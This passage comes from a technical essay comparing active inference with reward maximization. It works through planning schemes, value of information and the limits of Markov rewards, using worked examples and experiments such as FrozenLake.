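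The theorems also don't cover problems without a last step, which are common in reinforcement learning. Da Costa and colleagues note that active inference will not necessarily solve these problems, because it plans only a finite number of steps ahead. An agent can act optimally over its planning horizon and still do badly over a longer period. The simulated rat got stuck behind a barrier of unpleasant squares when it planned fewer than four moves ahead, and choosing those moves optimally would not have freed it.

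### When the agent prefers the worse gamble

The effect of β is clearest in a problem with a single decision and two possible results, with rewards of 1 and 0. Action A always leads to the reward of 1, while action B leads to it with probability 0.731, so a reward maximizer chooses A.

At β = 1, the preference distribution gives the rewarding state a probability of 0.731. Action B produces that state with the same probability, so its KL divergence from the preference distribution is zero. Action A always produces the rewarding state, so its divergence is ln(1/0.731), or 0.313. The agent therefore chooses B, although B has less expected reward.

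| β | Preferred probability of the rewarding state | G of A | G of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0 | B |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.083 | B |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.273 | A |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.769 | A |

To find where the choice changes, compare what each action offers. A has an extra 0.269 in expected reward, which is worth 0.269β. B has an entropy of 0.582 nats, and A has none. So the agent switches to A when

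β > 0.582/0.269 ≈ 2.16

Increasing γ would not help. At β = 1, an agent with a higher γ would only choose B more reliably.

The agent calculates correctly at β = 1. B is the right action if the designer wanted the rewarding state to occur about 73% of the time. It is wrong only if the designer started with a reward function and meant C to represent it.

How large β must be for the choices to agree depends on the problem. If B succeeded 99% of the time, β would have to exceed 5.60 for the agent to choose A, and at 99.9% it would have to exceed 7.91. No finite β works for every problem, which is why the theorems are stated in the limit as β goes to infinity.

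For any one problem, though, some finite β is enough to make the agent choose a reward-maximizing plan. With N states and T steps, the entropy of a plan is at most T ln N. If reward-maximizing plans beat all others by at least Δ in expected reward, any β above T ln N/Δ is enough. For ten steps, 64 states and a gap of 0.1, this bound is about 416, but the real threshold is usually much lower.

The two accounts can disagree only when the results of actions are uncertain. If every action has a single known result, every plan has an entropy of zero, and the plan with the lowest G has the highest reward at any positive β. A chess program given its opponent's replies in advance would rank its plans in the same order under both accounts.

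Approximations can increase the disagreement. To save computation, many active inference programs score each time step separately and add the results, as if the states at different times were independent. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two states an agent will occupy for the next five steps. The sequence has an entropy of 0.69 nats, because the toss determines all five states, but adding the entropies of the five steps gives 3.47 nats. An agent that uses this shortcut favors lasting uncertainty more than G itself implies, and it needs a larger β to offset this. The shortcut doesn't change the expected reward, so the limit as β grows is the same.

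### Why the limit gives reward maximization

The central lemma follows from the formula for G. As β grows, differences in expected reward have a larger effect on G, while the entropy can't exceed a fixed amount. Once β is large enough, no difference in entropy can make up for a loss of expected reward, so the plans that minimize G are among those that maximize expected reward.

When two actions have equal expected reward, the active inference agent still prefers the one whose outcome has more entropy. Suppose one path always leads to the same fruit tree, and another leads with equal probability to either of two trees that are just as good. A reward maximizer is indifferent between the paths. The active inference agent takes the second, however large β becomes, because its outcome has 0.69 nats more entropy.

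Da Costa and colleagues describe this tie-break as keeping options open, but the phrase usually means something slightly different. The entropy of a plan measures how unpredictable its results are, not how many things the agent could do next. In a world without chance, a plan that ends at a crossroads and one that ends in a dead end both have zero entropy. The tie-break therefore favors plans with less predictable results, whether or not they leave the agent more choices.

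The lemma's proof finds the best plan at each finite β and then takes the limit of that choice as β grows. This order matters because if β were already infinite, C would give a positive probability only to sequences that stay in a highest-reward state at every step. An animal two moves from its food has no such sequence available, so every plan would have an infinite G and the animal could not choose between them. "Infinitely strong preferences" is therefore shorthand for what happens as β grows, and one could not simply give an agent such preferences.

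### Why the standard scheme fails after one step

Da Costa and colleagues compare both active inference schemes with a Bellman optimal policy. A policy is Bellman optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state at any time. The problems they consider always have at least one such policy and may have several.

The standard scheme chooses a first action by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that begin with it. When the agent looks only one step ahead, each plan is a single action, so the lemma is enough to show that the scheme is Bellman optimal in the limit. When the agent looks two or more steps ahead, the scheme is not guaranteed to be Bellman optimal, even in the limit.

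For example, suppose an animal on a riverbank has two moves to find food. It first chooses whether to cross the river, then turns left or right. If it crosses, the current carries it to one of two landing places with equal probability. The food lies between them, so the animal has to turn left from one and right from the other, and it can see where it has landed. If it stays, it finds food 60% of the time whichever way it turns. Finding food has a reward of 1, and every other outcome has a reward of 0.

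| First move | Then always left | Then always right | Then whichever way is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Stay | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The standard scheme uses only the two middle columns. Leaving out the constant, G is −0.5β − 0.693 for both plans that begin with crossing, because the landing place is the only random outcome. G is −0.6β − 0.673 for both plans that begin with staying. Each first move has two plans, so adding up their probabilities doesn't affect the comparison. The animal stays whenever β is above about 0.20, and a larger β strengthens its preference for staying.

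This is a failure of planning rather than of action. The standard scheme plans again after each observation, so if something put the animal on the far bank, it would see where it was, turn the right way and find the food every time. But when it decides whether to cross, it doesn't take into account that it will see where it is once it gets there. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* describes such an agent as planning "as if it would not be able to update beliefs" later on.

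That paper proves that, for a given reward, the best value an agent can obtain by planning for its future observations is at least as high as the value it can obtain by ignoring them. The difference is the *value of information*, which Howard introduced for single decisions in 1966. It is the reward that a decision maker would give up to have the observation before choosing. At the river it is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Information gain is measured in nats, but the value of information is measured in units of reward and is zero when the information would not change what the agent does.

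The scheme has another weakness at finite β, which does not involve chance. Suppose each of two first moves, X and Y, leaves the agent with ten second moves. After X, one of these leads to a reward of 1 and the other nine lead to nothing. After Y, all ten lead to a reward of 0.5. A reward maximizer chooses X. The standard scheme, however, gives weight to nine plans that it would never carry out. It compares totals proportional to exp(β) + 9 for X and 10 exp(β/2) for Y, so it chooses Y until β exceeds 2 ln 9, or about 4.39.

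This problem goes away as β grows, because the single best plan dominates the total. In a world without chance, the best fixed plan is also as good as the best policy, because there is nothing unexpected to react to. The standard scheme is then optimal over any number of steps in the limit of large β. The scheme fails over longer horizons in problems like the river, where the agent does best to wait and observe what happens before deciding what to do.

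### Can information gain make up the difference?

The standard scheme leaves out the agent's ability to react to what it observes, but *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* suggests that the scheme's credit for information gain partly compensates. An agent that doesn't plan to use information might still collect it because of that credit, and then use it when it plans again. The two-door agent does this when it looks one step ahead and reads the sign.

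The paper supports the idea with a theorem about three agents, all of which update their beliefs as they go. The first plans optimally for its future observations. The other two use open-loop planning, which ignores those observations, and one of these two gets a bonus for information gain. The theorem gives an upper limit on how much reward each open-loop agent can lose compared with the optimal one, and the limit is lower for the agent with the bonus.

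This does not prove that the bonus helps, because a smaller upper limit on the loss does not imply a smaller loss, and the paper describes the limits as conservative. The proof also assumes that each action brings at least 2 nats of information, which is more than an agent gets from learning which of seven equally likely possibilities is true, and far more than the 0.69 nats available from a cue in a T-maze. The improvement may also be small. With a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards no larger than 1, the bonus takes about 5% off the part of the limit that comes from ignoring future observations.

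The bonus hardly helps at the river. The animal learns where it has landed if it crosses and whether it was lucky if it stays. Crossing is only 0.02 nats more informative, so the animal crosses only if β is below 0.20. Both discoveries count toward information gain, although the animal can act on only one of them.

### Why the recursive scheme succeeds

Backward induction is the classic way to find a Bellman optimal policy. It starts with the last decision and finds the best action in every state. It then works back to the first decision one step at a time, finding the best action in every state given that the agent will choose the best actions afterward.

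In the river example, the animal's last decision is which way to turn. At each landing place the better turn has a value of 1, and on the near bank either turn has a value of 0.6. One step earlier, crossing has a value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 and staying has a value of 0.6, so the animal should cross.

Sophisticated inference calculates G in the same order. At either landing place, the right turn has a G of −β. The uncertain landing adds −0.693, so crossing has a G of −β − 0.693, compared with −0.6β − 0.673 for staying. Crossing has the lower G at every positive β, so the agent crosses.

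Da Costa and colleagues prove the general result by induction on the number of steps. The standard scheme already handles the case with one step left. Suppose the agent will act optimally from the second step on. Its G for a first action is then −β times the expected reward of taking that action and acting optimally afterward, minus an entropy that can't exceed a fixed amount. As β grows, the reward term outweighs the entropy, so the first action is optimal too. Repeating this argument proves the result for any finite number of steps. Where several actions are equally good, the agent again takes the one with the most entropy.

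This proof applies to the version in which the agent expects always to take the best later action. The original version uses softmax probabilities instead, so the two can differ at finite β. As β grows, the gaps in G grow too, so the probabilities concentrate on the best actions and the two versions come to agree.

Friston and colleagues had already pointed out that their recursion resembles the Bellman equation, the formula behind backward induction. They say that theirs deals with beliefs about states rather than the states themselves. This difference holds for the Bellman equation in an MDP, but in a POMDP, reinforcement learning researchers also write the equation over beliefs, so planning over beliefs doesn't distinguish the two accounts.

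### When the agent can't observe the state

In a POMDP, G also includes ambiguity, so with preferences over states it becomes

G(a) = −βE[R(s)] − H[Q(s|a)] + E[H[P(o|s)]] + constant

The new term can't exceed a fixed amount either, so the same argument applies. In the limit, the plans that minimize G maximize expected reward if the agent's beliefs are exact. Among equally rewarding plans, the agent now prefers those with varied future states and unambiguous observations.

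Da Costa and colleagues prove this agreement for fixed plans. The best fixed plan in a T-maze finds food only half the time, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave sensibly there. They also state that when beliefs take the place of states, the standard scheme still maximizes reward over one step but not beyond, and the recursive scheme still does so over any finite horizon. They don't prove this separately, but the same induction seems to work.

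The difference between plans and policies also affects an argument for active inference. Friston and colleagues describe a gambling machine with the same structure as the T-maze. Either the left or the right arm adds to the player's winnings, and the other takes away from them. The middle arm shows which is which, and a player who has pulled the left or right arm can't switch to the other. Friston and colleagues say that this game confounds agents that follow Bayesian decision theory, because the expected payoff is the same for every sequence of moves.

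That is true of fixed sequences, but a player who maximizes expected payoff by backward induction pulls the middle arm first, just as a reward maximizer visits the cue. Only players who can't plan to use what they learn go wrong in this game.

Friston and colleagues accept much of this elsewhere in the same paper. They say that in the zero-temperature limit, sophisticated inference reduces to Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, in which an agent treats unknown features of its world as hidden states and plans for how its beliefs about them will change. They see a remaining difference in that G makes an agent look for information beyond what its task requires.

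That difference depends on β. According to *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, when preferences are over observations, the recursive scheme's objective is the reward maximizer's objective plus information gain weighted by 1/β. If β is too small, the information gain term can distract the agent from its task. For example, the two-door agent whose sign is right 60% of the time opens a door for information it can't use whenever β is below about 1.12, because the information gain of 0.673 nats then exceeds the penalty of 0.6β.

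In the limit, information for its own sake affects an agent's choice only between plans with equal reward. An agent that plans recursively will still visit the cue in a T-maze, but only because doing so helps it find food. The theorems therefore show that the two accounts agree when the information term, which active inference researchers most often cite as the theory's advantage, does nothing more than break ties.

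Programs may not reach the limit even with a very large β. The published version of sophisticated inference ignores unlikely branches and does not generally compute exact beliefs. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that how well it maximizes reward in practice will depend on how accurate its inferences are, but they still expect it to "vastly outperform" the standard scheme on most reward tasks. The theorems make this plausible for tasks like the river, but they don't show how large the advantage is or how often such tasks arise.

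### What follows from the theorems

Reward maximization is a limiting case of active inference, reached when the agent's preferences come from the reward function and become arbitrarily strong. An engineer who has a reward function can therefore use an active inference agent to pursue it, but the agent has to plan recursively. The failure of the standard scheme, which uses fixed plans, may matter more in practice, because most applications of active inference used that scheme when Friston and colleagues proposed recursive planning.

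The limit does not make active inference the more fundamental theory, for much the same reason that the earlier reductions of G did not. The proof uses almost nothing about entropy except that it is bounded. If an agent maximized the sum of β times its reward and the number of left turns it made in a finite number of steps, the same proof would show that it maximizes reward as β goes to infinity, with ties broken in favor of turning left. The case for entropy and information gain has to rest on what they contribute at finite β, where the two accounts differ.

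Some active inference researchers would also reject the translation that the theorems start from. *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* denies that the objective of active inference is to maximize reward or minimize cost. In its account, rewards mark states that an agent is likely to revisit, and punishments are constraints that mark states it is never found in. The formula exp(βR) instead puts both on one scale, so a large enough reward can always compensate for a small risk of punishment.

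If we take "never" literally, the preference distribution gives punishment a probability of zero, and any plan with any chance of punishment has an infinite G. The agent would not risk punishment for any amount of food, and if every available plan carried some risk, it couldn't choose among them. The theorems don't cover this agent, because they assume finite rewards, and exp(βR) is never zero when β and R are finite.

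## Can a reward function express everything that expected free energy expresses?

The theorems about strong preferences show how to turn a reward function into an active inference agent. If every agent that minimizes expected free energy, G, also maximized some reward, critics who see the two accounts as one theory in two notations would have a much stronger case. A reward that depends on the agent's actions and beliefs can express everything G does, but a reward that depends only on outcomes can't.

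### Expected free energy as a reward

An agent that observes the state and plans with sophisticated inference is the easiest case. In the version that Da Costa and colleagues analyze, the G of an action has two parts. One is the KL divergence of the predicted next state from the preference distribution C, and the other is the expected G of the best action after that. The divergence depends only on the present state and the action, so we can define

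r(s,a) = −KL[P(s′|s,a) ‖ C(s′)]

and write W(s,a) for −G. The recursion becomes

W(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[max W(s′,a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. This is the Bellman equation for an agent with reward r and no discounting. The agent therefore maximizes an ordinary reward, however strong or weak its preferences are. The limit of large β matters only if the agent has to agree with the particular reward function that a designer started from.

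The drawback is that r depends on how the world works as well as on what the agent wants. For the animal with preferences of 0.8 for seeds and 0.2 for nuts, a lever that always delivers seeds has a reward of ln 0.8, or about −0.22. If the owner refills the machine so that it delivers nuts one time in five, the reward rises to 0, although the animal's preferences have not changed.

The expected reward of an ordinary reinforcement learning agent would also change with the refill. If the agent received −0.22 for seeds and −1.61 for nuts, which are the logs of 0.8 and 0.2, the refilled lever would have an expected reward of −0.50. But an expected reward is an average of fixed numbers, so no rewards for seeds and nuts can give −0.22 when seeds are certain, −1.61 when nuts are certain and 0 for the mixture. The difference between −0.50 and 0 is the entropy of the mixture.

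A designer who gives r to a reinforcement learning algorithm therefore has to recalculate it for each new environment, and an agent that is still learning its transitions has to revise its reward as it learns. With a preference distribution, the designer writes 0.8 and 0.2 once. This advantage depends on the formulation. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* points out that some versions of active inference derive C from the agent's predictive model by averaging over actions, rather than specifying it separately. In those versions, a change in the environment could change the preferences too.

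The same paper discusses the maximum occupancy principle, a theory in which agents have no preferred outcomes and seek only to take varied actions and reach varied states. Its supporters write it as reward maximization, with a reward that is higher for improbable actions and improbable next states. Since even a theory without preferences can be written this way, showing that G can be too does little to support reward maximization.

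### Preferring a lottery to both of its prizes

Suppose C gives a probability of 1/2 to each of two outcomes, left and right, and the agent has three buttons. One always produces left, another always produces right, and the third tosses a fair coin to choose between them. The KL divergence from C is ln 2 (about 0.693) for each of the first two buttons and 0 for the third, so the agent strictly prefers the coin toss.

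No agent that maximizes the expected utility of outcomes can prefer a fair coin flip between left and right to both left and right. If left is worth u and right is worth v, the coin flip is worth (u + v)/2, which can't be more than the larger of u and v. The independence axiom rules out this preference, and Bowling and colleagues list it among the conditions for the reward hypothesis. Under this axiom, an agent weakly prefers A to B if and only if it weakly prefers a lottery with some chance of A to the same lottery with B in place of A.

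A sure left is equivalent to a coin with left on both sides. The fair coin differs from it only in having right on one side, so by independence, an agent that strictly prefers the fair coin to a sure left must strictly prefer right to left. By the same argument, if it also strictly prefers the fair coin to a sure right, it must strictly prefer left to right, which contradicts the first preference.

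The reward function r(s,a) still reproduces the choice, because it assigns value to pressing the coin button rather than to the result. If someone rewired the button to always produce left, the agent would stop preferring it, and the old reward function would no longer match the agent's preference.

People sometimes prefer a lottery to any of its prizes. A parent with one concert ticket and two children may think it better to toss a coin than to give the ticket to either child. A defender of expected utility can reply that the outcomes differ, since losing a fair toss is not the same as having a parent who chose your sister. This reply makes the procedure part of the outcome, much as r(s,a) makes the reward depend on the button. But the parent tosses the coin because it is fair, while the active inference agent prefers the coin whenever C is evenly divided between two outcomes, whether or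 not fairness or anything else is at stake.

### Dividing time between two outcomes

Sajid and colleagues' contrast between matching and maximizing suggested that the animal would eat seeds about four times in five. Minimizing G doesn't generally produce this ratio. Suppose one lever always gives seeds and another always gives nuts. G is 0.22 for seeds and 1.61 for nuts at every step, whatever the animal has eaten so far, so an animal that always takes the action with the lowest G eats seeds every time. The fixed plan with the lowest total G is also to choose seeds at every step.

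The animal would eat seeds four times in five if it sampled its actions from the softmax function at γ = 1, since exp(−0.22) ≈ 0.8 and exp(−1.61) ≈ 0.2. An agent with rewards of −0.22 and −1.61 would do the same if it sampled its actions in the same way. The matching comes from the sampling rule, which either agent can use.

An agent that aims for a mixture over time needs an objective that depends on how it divides its time. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues study such objectives in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (2021), using the occupancy d(s,a), the share of time an agent spends taking action a in state s. Ordinary expected reward is a weighted sum of these shares. The paper covers a wider class of goals, in which the agent minimizes a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of d. Examples include matching a target distribution, as measured by KL divergence, and spreading its time as evenly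 as possible.

They prove that for some of these goals no fixed reward is enough. For any reward in an MDP, at least one deterministic policy is optimal. If the animal always faces the same two levers, its only deterministic policies are always choosing seeds and always choosing nuts. Any fixed reward that makes the 80:20 mixture of seeds and nuts optimal also makes at least one of these policies optimal, so it can't single out the mixture.

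Zahavy and colleagues solve the problem by letting the reward change. They set up a game between two players. One is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that maximizes the current reward, and the other sets that reward according to how the first has divided its time so far. For the animal, a suitable reward for each food is ln(target share/actual share), up to a constant.

| Seeds eaten so far | Reward for seeds | Reward for nuts | What the animal eats next |
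|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.47 | −0.92 | Seeds |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | −0.12 | 0.69 | Nuts |

The average of the policies converges on the solution under certain conditions, including a limit on the size of the rewards. With the suggested algorithms, the error after K rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

Reward is therefore enough in the sense that a reward-maximizing algorithm can do all the learning. But someone still has to supply the convex function, which defines the goal. The reward has to keep changing from round to round, because it would lead the animal away from that goal if it stopped. This limits what reward can express, but it doesn't favor active inference, because an agent that minimizes G step by step doesn't have this kind of goal either.

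### What information is worth to a reward maximizer

The best-known advantage of active inference is its credit for information gain, which applies when the agent can't observe the state. To see how much of this advantage a reward maximizer lacks, suppose the two-door agent has two steps and ordinary rewards of +3 for winning, −6 for losing and 0 for everything else. Its score includes no credit for information.

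If the agent believes with probability p that the prize is on the left, opening the left door has an expected reward of 3p − 6(1 − p), or 9p − 6. This is better than waiting only if p is above 2/3. At p = 0.5, the agent expects −1.5 from opening either door and 0 from waiting twice. If it first reads a reliable sign, it can then open the correct door, for an expected reward of 3. The agent therefore reads the sign without any separate reward for gaining information, and would still do so if reading reduced its reward by any amount less than 3.

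| How often the sign is right | Best second move | Value of reading, in reward | Information gain, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Open the indicated door | 3.0 | 0.693 |
| 80% | Open the indicated door | 1.2 | 0.193 |
| 60% | Wait | 0 | 0.020 |
| 50% | Wait | 0 | 0 |

The two measures differ for the sign that is right 60% of the time. Seeing this sign changes the agent's belief, but only to 0.6 or 0.4, and waiting is still the best action at either value.

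A graph of the agent's best expected reward against its belief p shows why information can't hurt it. Each action's expected reward is a straight line, and the best expected reward follows whichever line is highest. The resulting graph is flat between 1/3 and 2/3 and rises to 3 at either end. An observation can raise or lower p, but the average of the possible new values equals the old value. The best expected reward, averaged over the new values, can't be less than it was at the old value, and it is greater only if the new points on the graph lie on different lines.

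*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* shows that the reward an agent can expect to gain by updating its belief before committing to a plan is at most a fixed multiple of the square root of the information gain. An observation that carries no information therefore has no value. Information gain sets no corresponding lower limit, as the 60% sign shows.

### When credit for information helps

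An agent that plans far enough ahead over its beliefs already accounts for all the ways information can increase its reward, so a separate bonus for information gain is redundant. The bonus can help an agent that plans less well, such as the two-door agent that looks only one step ahead.

*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* describes some common shortcuts with a similar weakness. One of them, QMDP, saves computation by assuming that the agent will observe the state fully after its next action. A two-door agent that uses QMDP values waiting at 3, because it assumes that it will know where the prize is by the next step. If reading the sign reduces the reward even slightly, the agent keeps waiting and never learns where the prize is. Reinforcement learning researchers developed remedies before expected free energy existed, including agents that switch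 to reducing their uncertainty when it is too high.

Eck, Soh and colleagues help planners with short horizons by adding a measure of the quality of the agent's beliefs to the function it optimizes. This gives the planner hints about where it might find rewards beyond its horizon, and they report that it collected more reward as a result. Such a bonus helps most when the observation is within the agent's horizon and the benefit is outside it, as when a map is one step away and the treasure it shows is twenty steps away.

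Potential-based reward shaping, the technique they adapt, differs from expected free energy in that it rewards the agent according to the change in a score from one step to the next. If the score measures the agent's certainty, the agent gains reward when it becomes more certain and loses the same amount when it becomes less certain.

### Rewards that depend on beliefs

*A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya, Buffet and colleagues, 2010) lets the reward depend on the agent's belief, so that reducing uncertainty can be an aim in itself. For example, a surveillance system might have to locate an intruder and leave the response to people.

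Belief-dependent rewards are enough to translate G into reward when the state is hidden. If b is the agent's belief, the reward is

r(b,a) = E[ln C(o′)] + information gain

where o′ is the next observation. An agent that plans recursively maximizes the total of this reward and expects to update its belief after every observation. An agent that compares fixed plans maximizes the same reward, under a model in which it never learns anything from what it will observe. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* uses this to show that both schemes are reward maximization in an MDP whose states are beliefs.

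Information gain from a reliable sign is an unusual reward because it falls as the agent becomes surer and has less to learn. A belief-dependent reward for certainty, such as the negative entropy of the belief, rises instead. That reward is convex, and Araya and colleagues prove that a convex reward makes the value function convex too, a property that many POMDP planners exploit. Information gain is concave, so their proof does not cover it.

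Suppose a coin is lying heads up and the agent knows this. It can leave the coin alone, or toss it and look. It will know the state of the coin either way, so an agent rewarded for certainty, or only for the change in its certainty, is indifferent. But tossing the coin and looking has an information gain of 0.693 nats. If the agent has no preference between heads and tails, minimizing G makes it toss the coin repeatedly, because each toss creates new uncertainty that looking resolves. It would do this even if it had to give up a snack with a log preference of 0.5 at every step.

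The ambiguity term doesn't prevent this, because the agent can see how the coin has landed. Novelty differs because it shrinks as the agent's counts grow. Stronger preferences would also help. If the designer doubled them, the snack would be worth 1 and the agent would take it.

This is another form of the preference for a lottery. When an agent will observe the next state completely, the information it expects to gain equals the entropy of that state. An agent that prefers the coin button to either of its results therefore has the same motive as one that keeps tossing a coin to see how it lands.

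A supporter of active inference could argue that curiosity without a known use is valuable in an open-ended world, because nobody can foresee which facts will matter. This is a reasonable argument for learning lasting features of the environment, but a weaker one for expected free energy (G) as a whole, because G assigns the same value to a fact that will be out of date at the next coin toss.

### The formal limits of reward

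These examples concern one rival objective, but there are also more general results about which tasks a reward function can express. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer who chooses a reward function to convey a task to a learning agent. The reward must be Markov, meaning that it depends on the current step and not on earlier history. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of sequences of states and actions.

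"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories. It proves that each kind includes tasks no Markov reward can capture. One of its examples has two states, two actions in each, and three acceptable policies out of four. Suppose a robot passes two doors at night, and its owner will accept one door left unlocked but not both. If the three acceptable policies are to earn the same reward, locking the second door must earn as much as leaving it unlocked, and the same must be true of the first door. Leaving both doors unlocked then earns as much as the acceptable policies, so the reward can't exclude it.

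A penalty for each unlocked door would make the forbidden policy the worst, but the robot would then always lock both doors, and the reward would not capture the owner's indifference to one being left unlocked. A reward that depended on history could penalize only the second unlocked door. Abel and colleagues set such rewards aside partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly that the rewards are hard to learn from. They also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable Markov reward for a task or establish that none exists.

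*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that if a Markov reward can be several numbers instead of one, then for any set of deterministic policies there is a reward that characterizes it. This supports Vamplew and colleagues' case for multiple rewards.

Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals as policies, because an agent whose goal is just a list of acceptable behavior needs no intelligence beyond what it takes to carry out the list. They instead define a goal as a preference ordering over histories of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories, without reference to any environment. They then ask which of these orderings a reward function can represent.

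Four axioms from expected utility theory guarantee that a utility function over histories exists. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness), and its preferences don't form cycles (transitivity). Mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion doesn't change which of the two it prefers (independence). If B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity). The reward for each step can then be the increase in utility it brings, but calculating that reward may require the agent to remember everything that has happened.

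Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom for Markov rewards. It requires that putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by that step's discount, a number between 0 and 1. They prove that an ordering satisfies all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward with such discounts represents it.

At finite β, G fails this test because its preference for the coin violates independence for outcomes. Including the agent's actions in the history doesn't solve the problem. When the agent presses the coin button and gets left, that step's contribution to G depends on the probability of getting right, which the history doesn't record. The theorem is consistent with taking G as a counterexample to the reward hypothesis, and also with saying that preferring a coin toss to both of its results was never part of what people mean by a goal.

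*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function cannot encode goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. A person who can't rank justice against mercy violates the completeness axiom of expected utility theory, and a person who wouldn't trade any safety for any amount of food violates the continuity axiom. Active inference agents with finite log preferences have the same limit.

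### Exchanging beliefs for utilities

The complete class theorem, which Abraham Wald developed in statistics in the 1940s, offers another way to translate between goals and beliefs. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* interprets it to mean that for any reward function and any choices, some prior beliefs make those choices Bayes optimal. This needs an exception for choices that are worse than an alternative in every possible state. For example, if the two-door agent could throw away 6 points, no belief about the prize would justify doing so.

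Beliefs and utilities are partly interchangeable because expected utility multiplies them together. We can double the probability of a state and halve all the utilities in that state without changing any choice. Here are two agents with different beliefs about the prize:

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the prize is on the left | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Utility of opening left, if the prize is left / right | 3 / −6 | 4.8 / −2.4 |
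| Utility of opening right, if the prize is left / right | −6 / 3 | −9.6 / 1.2 |
| Expected utility of opening left | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Expected utility of opening right | −4.2 | −4.2 |

The first agent is fairly sure the prize is on the left, while the second has no idea where it is but cares more about what happens if it is on the left. Both open the left door. They also respond alike to new evidence. If they first read a sign that is accurate 80% of the time and it points right, both prefer to wait. To tell them apart, an observer would have to ask for their forecasts, offer a bet with winnings they value equally wherever the prize is, or examine how they work inside.

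This gives some support to the idea that goals can take the form of beliefs, since choices alone may not reveal which parts of an agent are goals and which are beliefs. But the theorem starts with a reward function and pairs it with beliefs, so it doesn't show that an agent can do without reward. Those beliefs are also forecasts about the world, whereas a preference distribution is not a forecast. No belief about the odds can explain a strict preference for the coin button, because the coin's expected utility lies between the utilities of its two results whatever probabilities the agent assigns to them.

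### Which differences survive

In this table, a difference survives if a fixed reward for states or outcomes can't reproduce it.

| Supposed difference | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference has preferences instead of rewards | No | The log of a preference can serve as a reward |
| Only active inference seeks useful information | No | A reward maximizer that plans over its beliefs reads the sign |
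| An active inference agent matches its preferences over time | No | Softmax sampling produces the matching, and a reward-based agent can use it too |
| Active inference can represent goals that a single scale can't | No | G is also a single number |
| An active inference agent may prefer a lottery to both of its prizes | Yes | The reward has to depend on the action and its odds |
| An active inference agent may seek information it can't use | Yes | The reward has to depend on the agent's beliefs |
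| The designer can keep the same preferences when the environment changes | Yes, if C is specified separately | The reward equivalent to G has to change with the transitions |

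## What do experiments comparing the two show?

If an agent knows the odds of everything that can happen in a task, plans for how its beliefs will change, calculates exactly and maximizes expected reward, then by definition no other agent can collect more reward on average. So when researchers score agents by reward and an active inference agent wins, the reward learner it beat must have known less, planned less well or explored less effectively. To compare the objectives themselves, an experiment has to give both agents the same knowledge and the same way of planning. Without these controls, an experiment can still show the benefit of a good world model, for example, but it can't show that expected free energy, G, is the better objective.

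### A frozen lake with two layouts

Sajid and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small version of FrozenLake, a standard reinforcement learning task. The agent starts in one corner of a 3-by-3 grid. One square has a frisbee and another is a hole, and each is three moves from the start. An episode ends when the agent reaches either square or after 15 moves, and the agent scores 100 if it has found the frisbee. In one version, the frisbee never moves. In the other, the frisbee and the hole swap places at episodes 21, 121, 141, 251 and 451. Each agent played 200 runs of 500 episodes.

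The active inference agent started with a model that specified how each move worked, the lake's two possible layouts, and what the agent would find in each. It only had to infer which layout it was in. Its log preferences were +4 for the frisbee and −4 for the hole.

Two of the reward learners used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each square from experience, without a model of the lake. One took a random action 10% of the time, and the other began by acting entirely at random and gradually stopped. The third, a Bayesian agent, had a model of the moves and counted where it had found reward, but it did not explicitly represent two layouts that could alternate. It used a form of Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a possible world from its beliefs and acts as if that world were real. This agent drew 50 worlds and averaged the results, which removes much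 of the randomness that normally makes Thompson sampling explore.

| Agent | Average score, fixed goal | Average score, changing goal |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Bayesian reward learner | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Q-learning, 10% random actions | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Q-learning, random actions fading out | 80.4 | 65.1 |
| Active inference without preferences | 50.0 | 50.2 |

With a fixed goal, the Bayesian reward learner did as well as the active inference agent. When the goal, a frisbee, first moved, the reward learners took about 40 episodes to recover. The Bayesian reward learner then took longer after each later move, because it had accumulated more counts that new observations had to outweigh. The active inference agent recovered after one episode.

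Its score of 98.9 is what an agent would get by simply going where the frisbee was last time and switching after falling into the hole. Such an agent guesses wrong in the first episode half the time and loses once after each of the five swaps, so on average it wins (500 − 0.5 − 5)/500 of its episodes, or 98.9%. Any agent that knows about the two layouts can behave this way, including a reward maximizer. Information gain doesn't explain the choice of square either, because reaching the hole reveals the layout just as well as reaching the frisbee.

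Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian reward learner with explicit beliefs about the layouts might have performed similarly. In a further test with a fixed goal, they translated several reward schemes into preferences, and the Bayesian and active inference agents behaved almost identically. The experiment therefore shows how much an agent gains from knowing that its goal can move and which two places it can be in.

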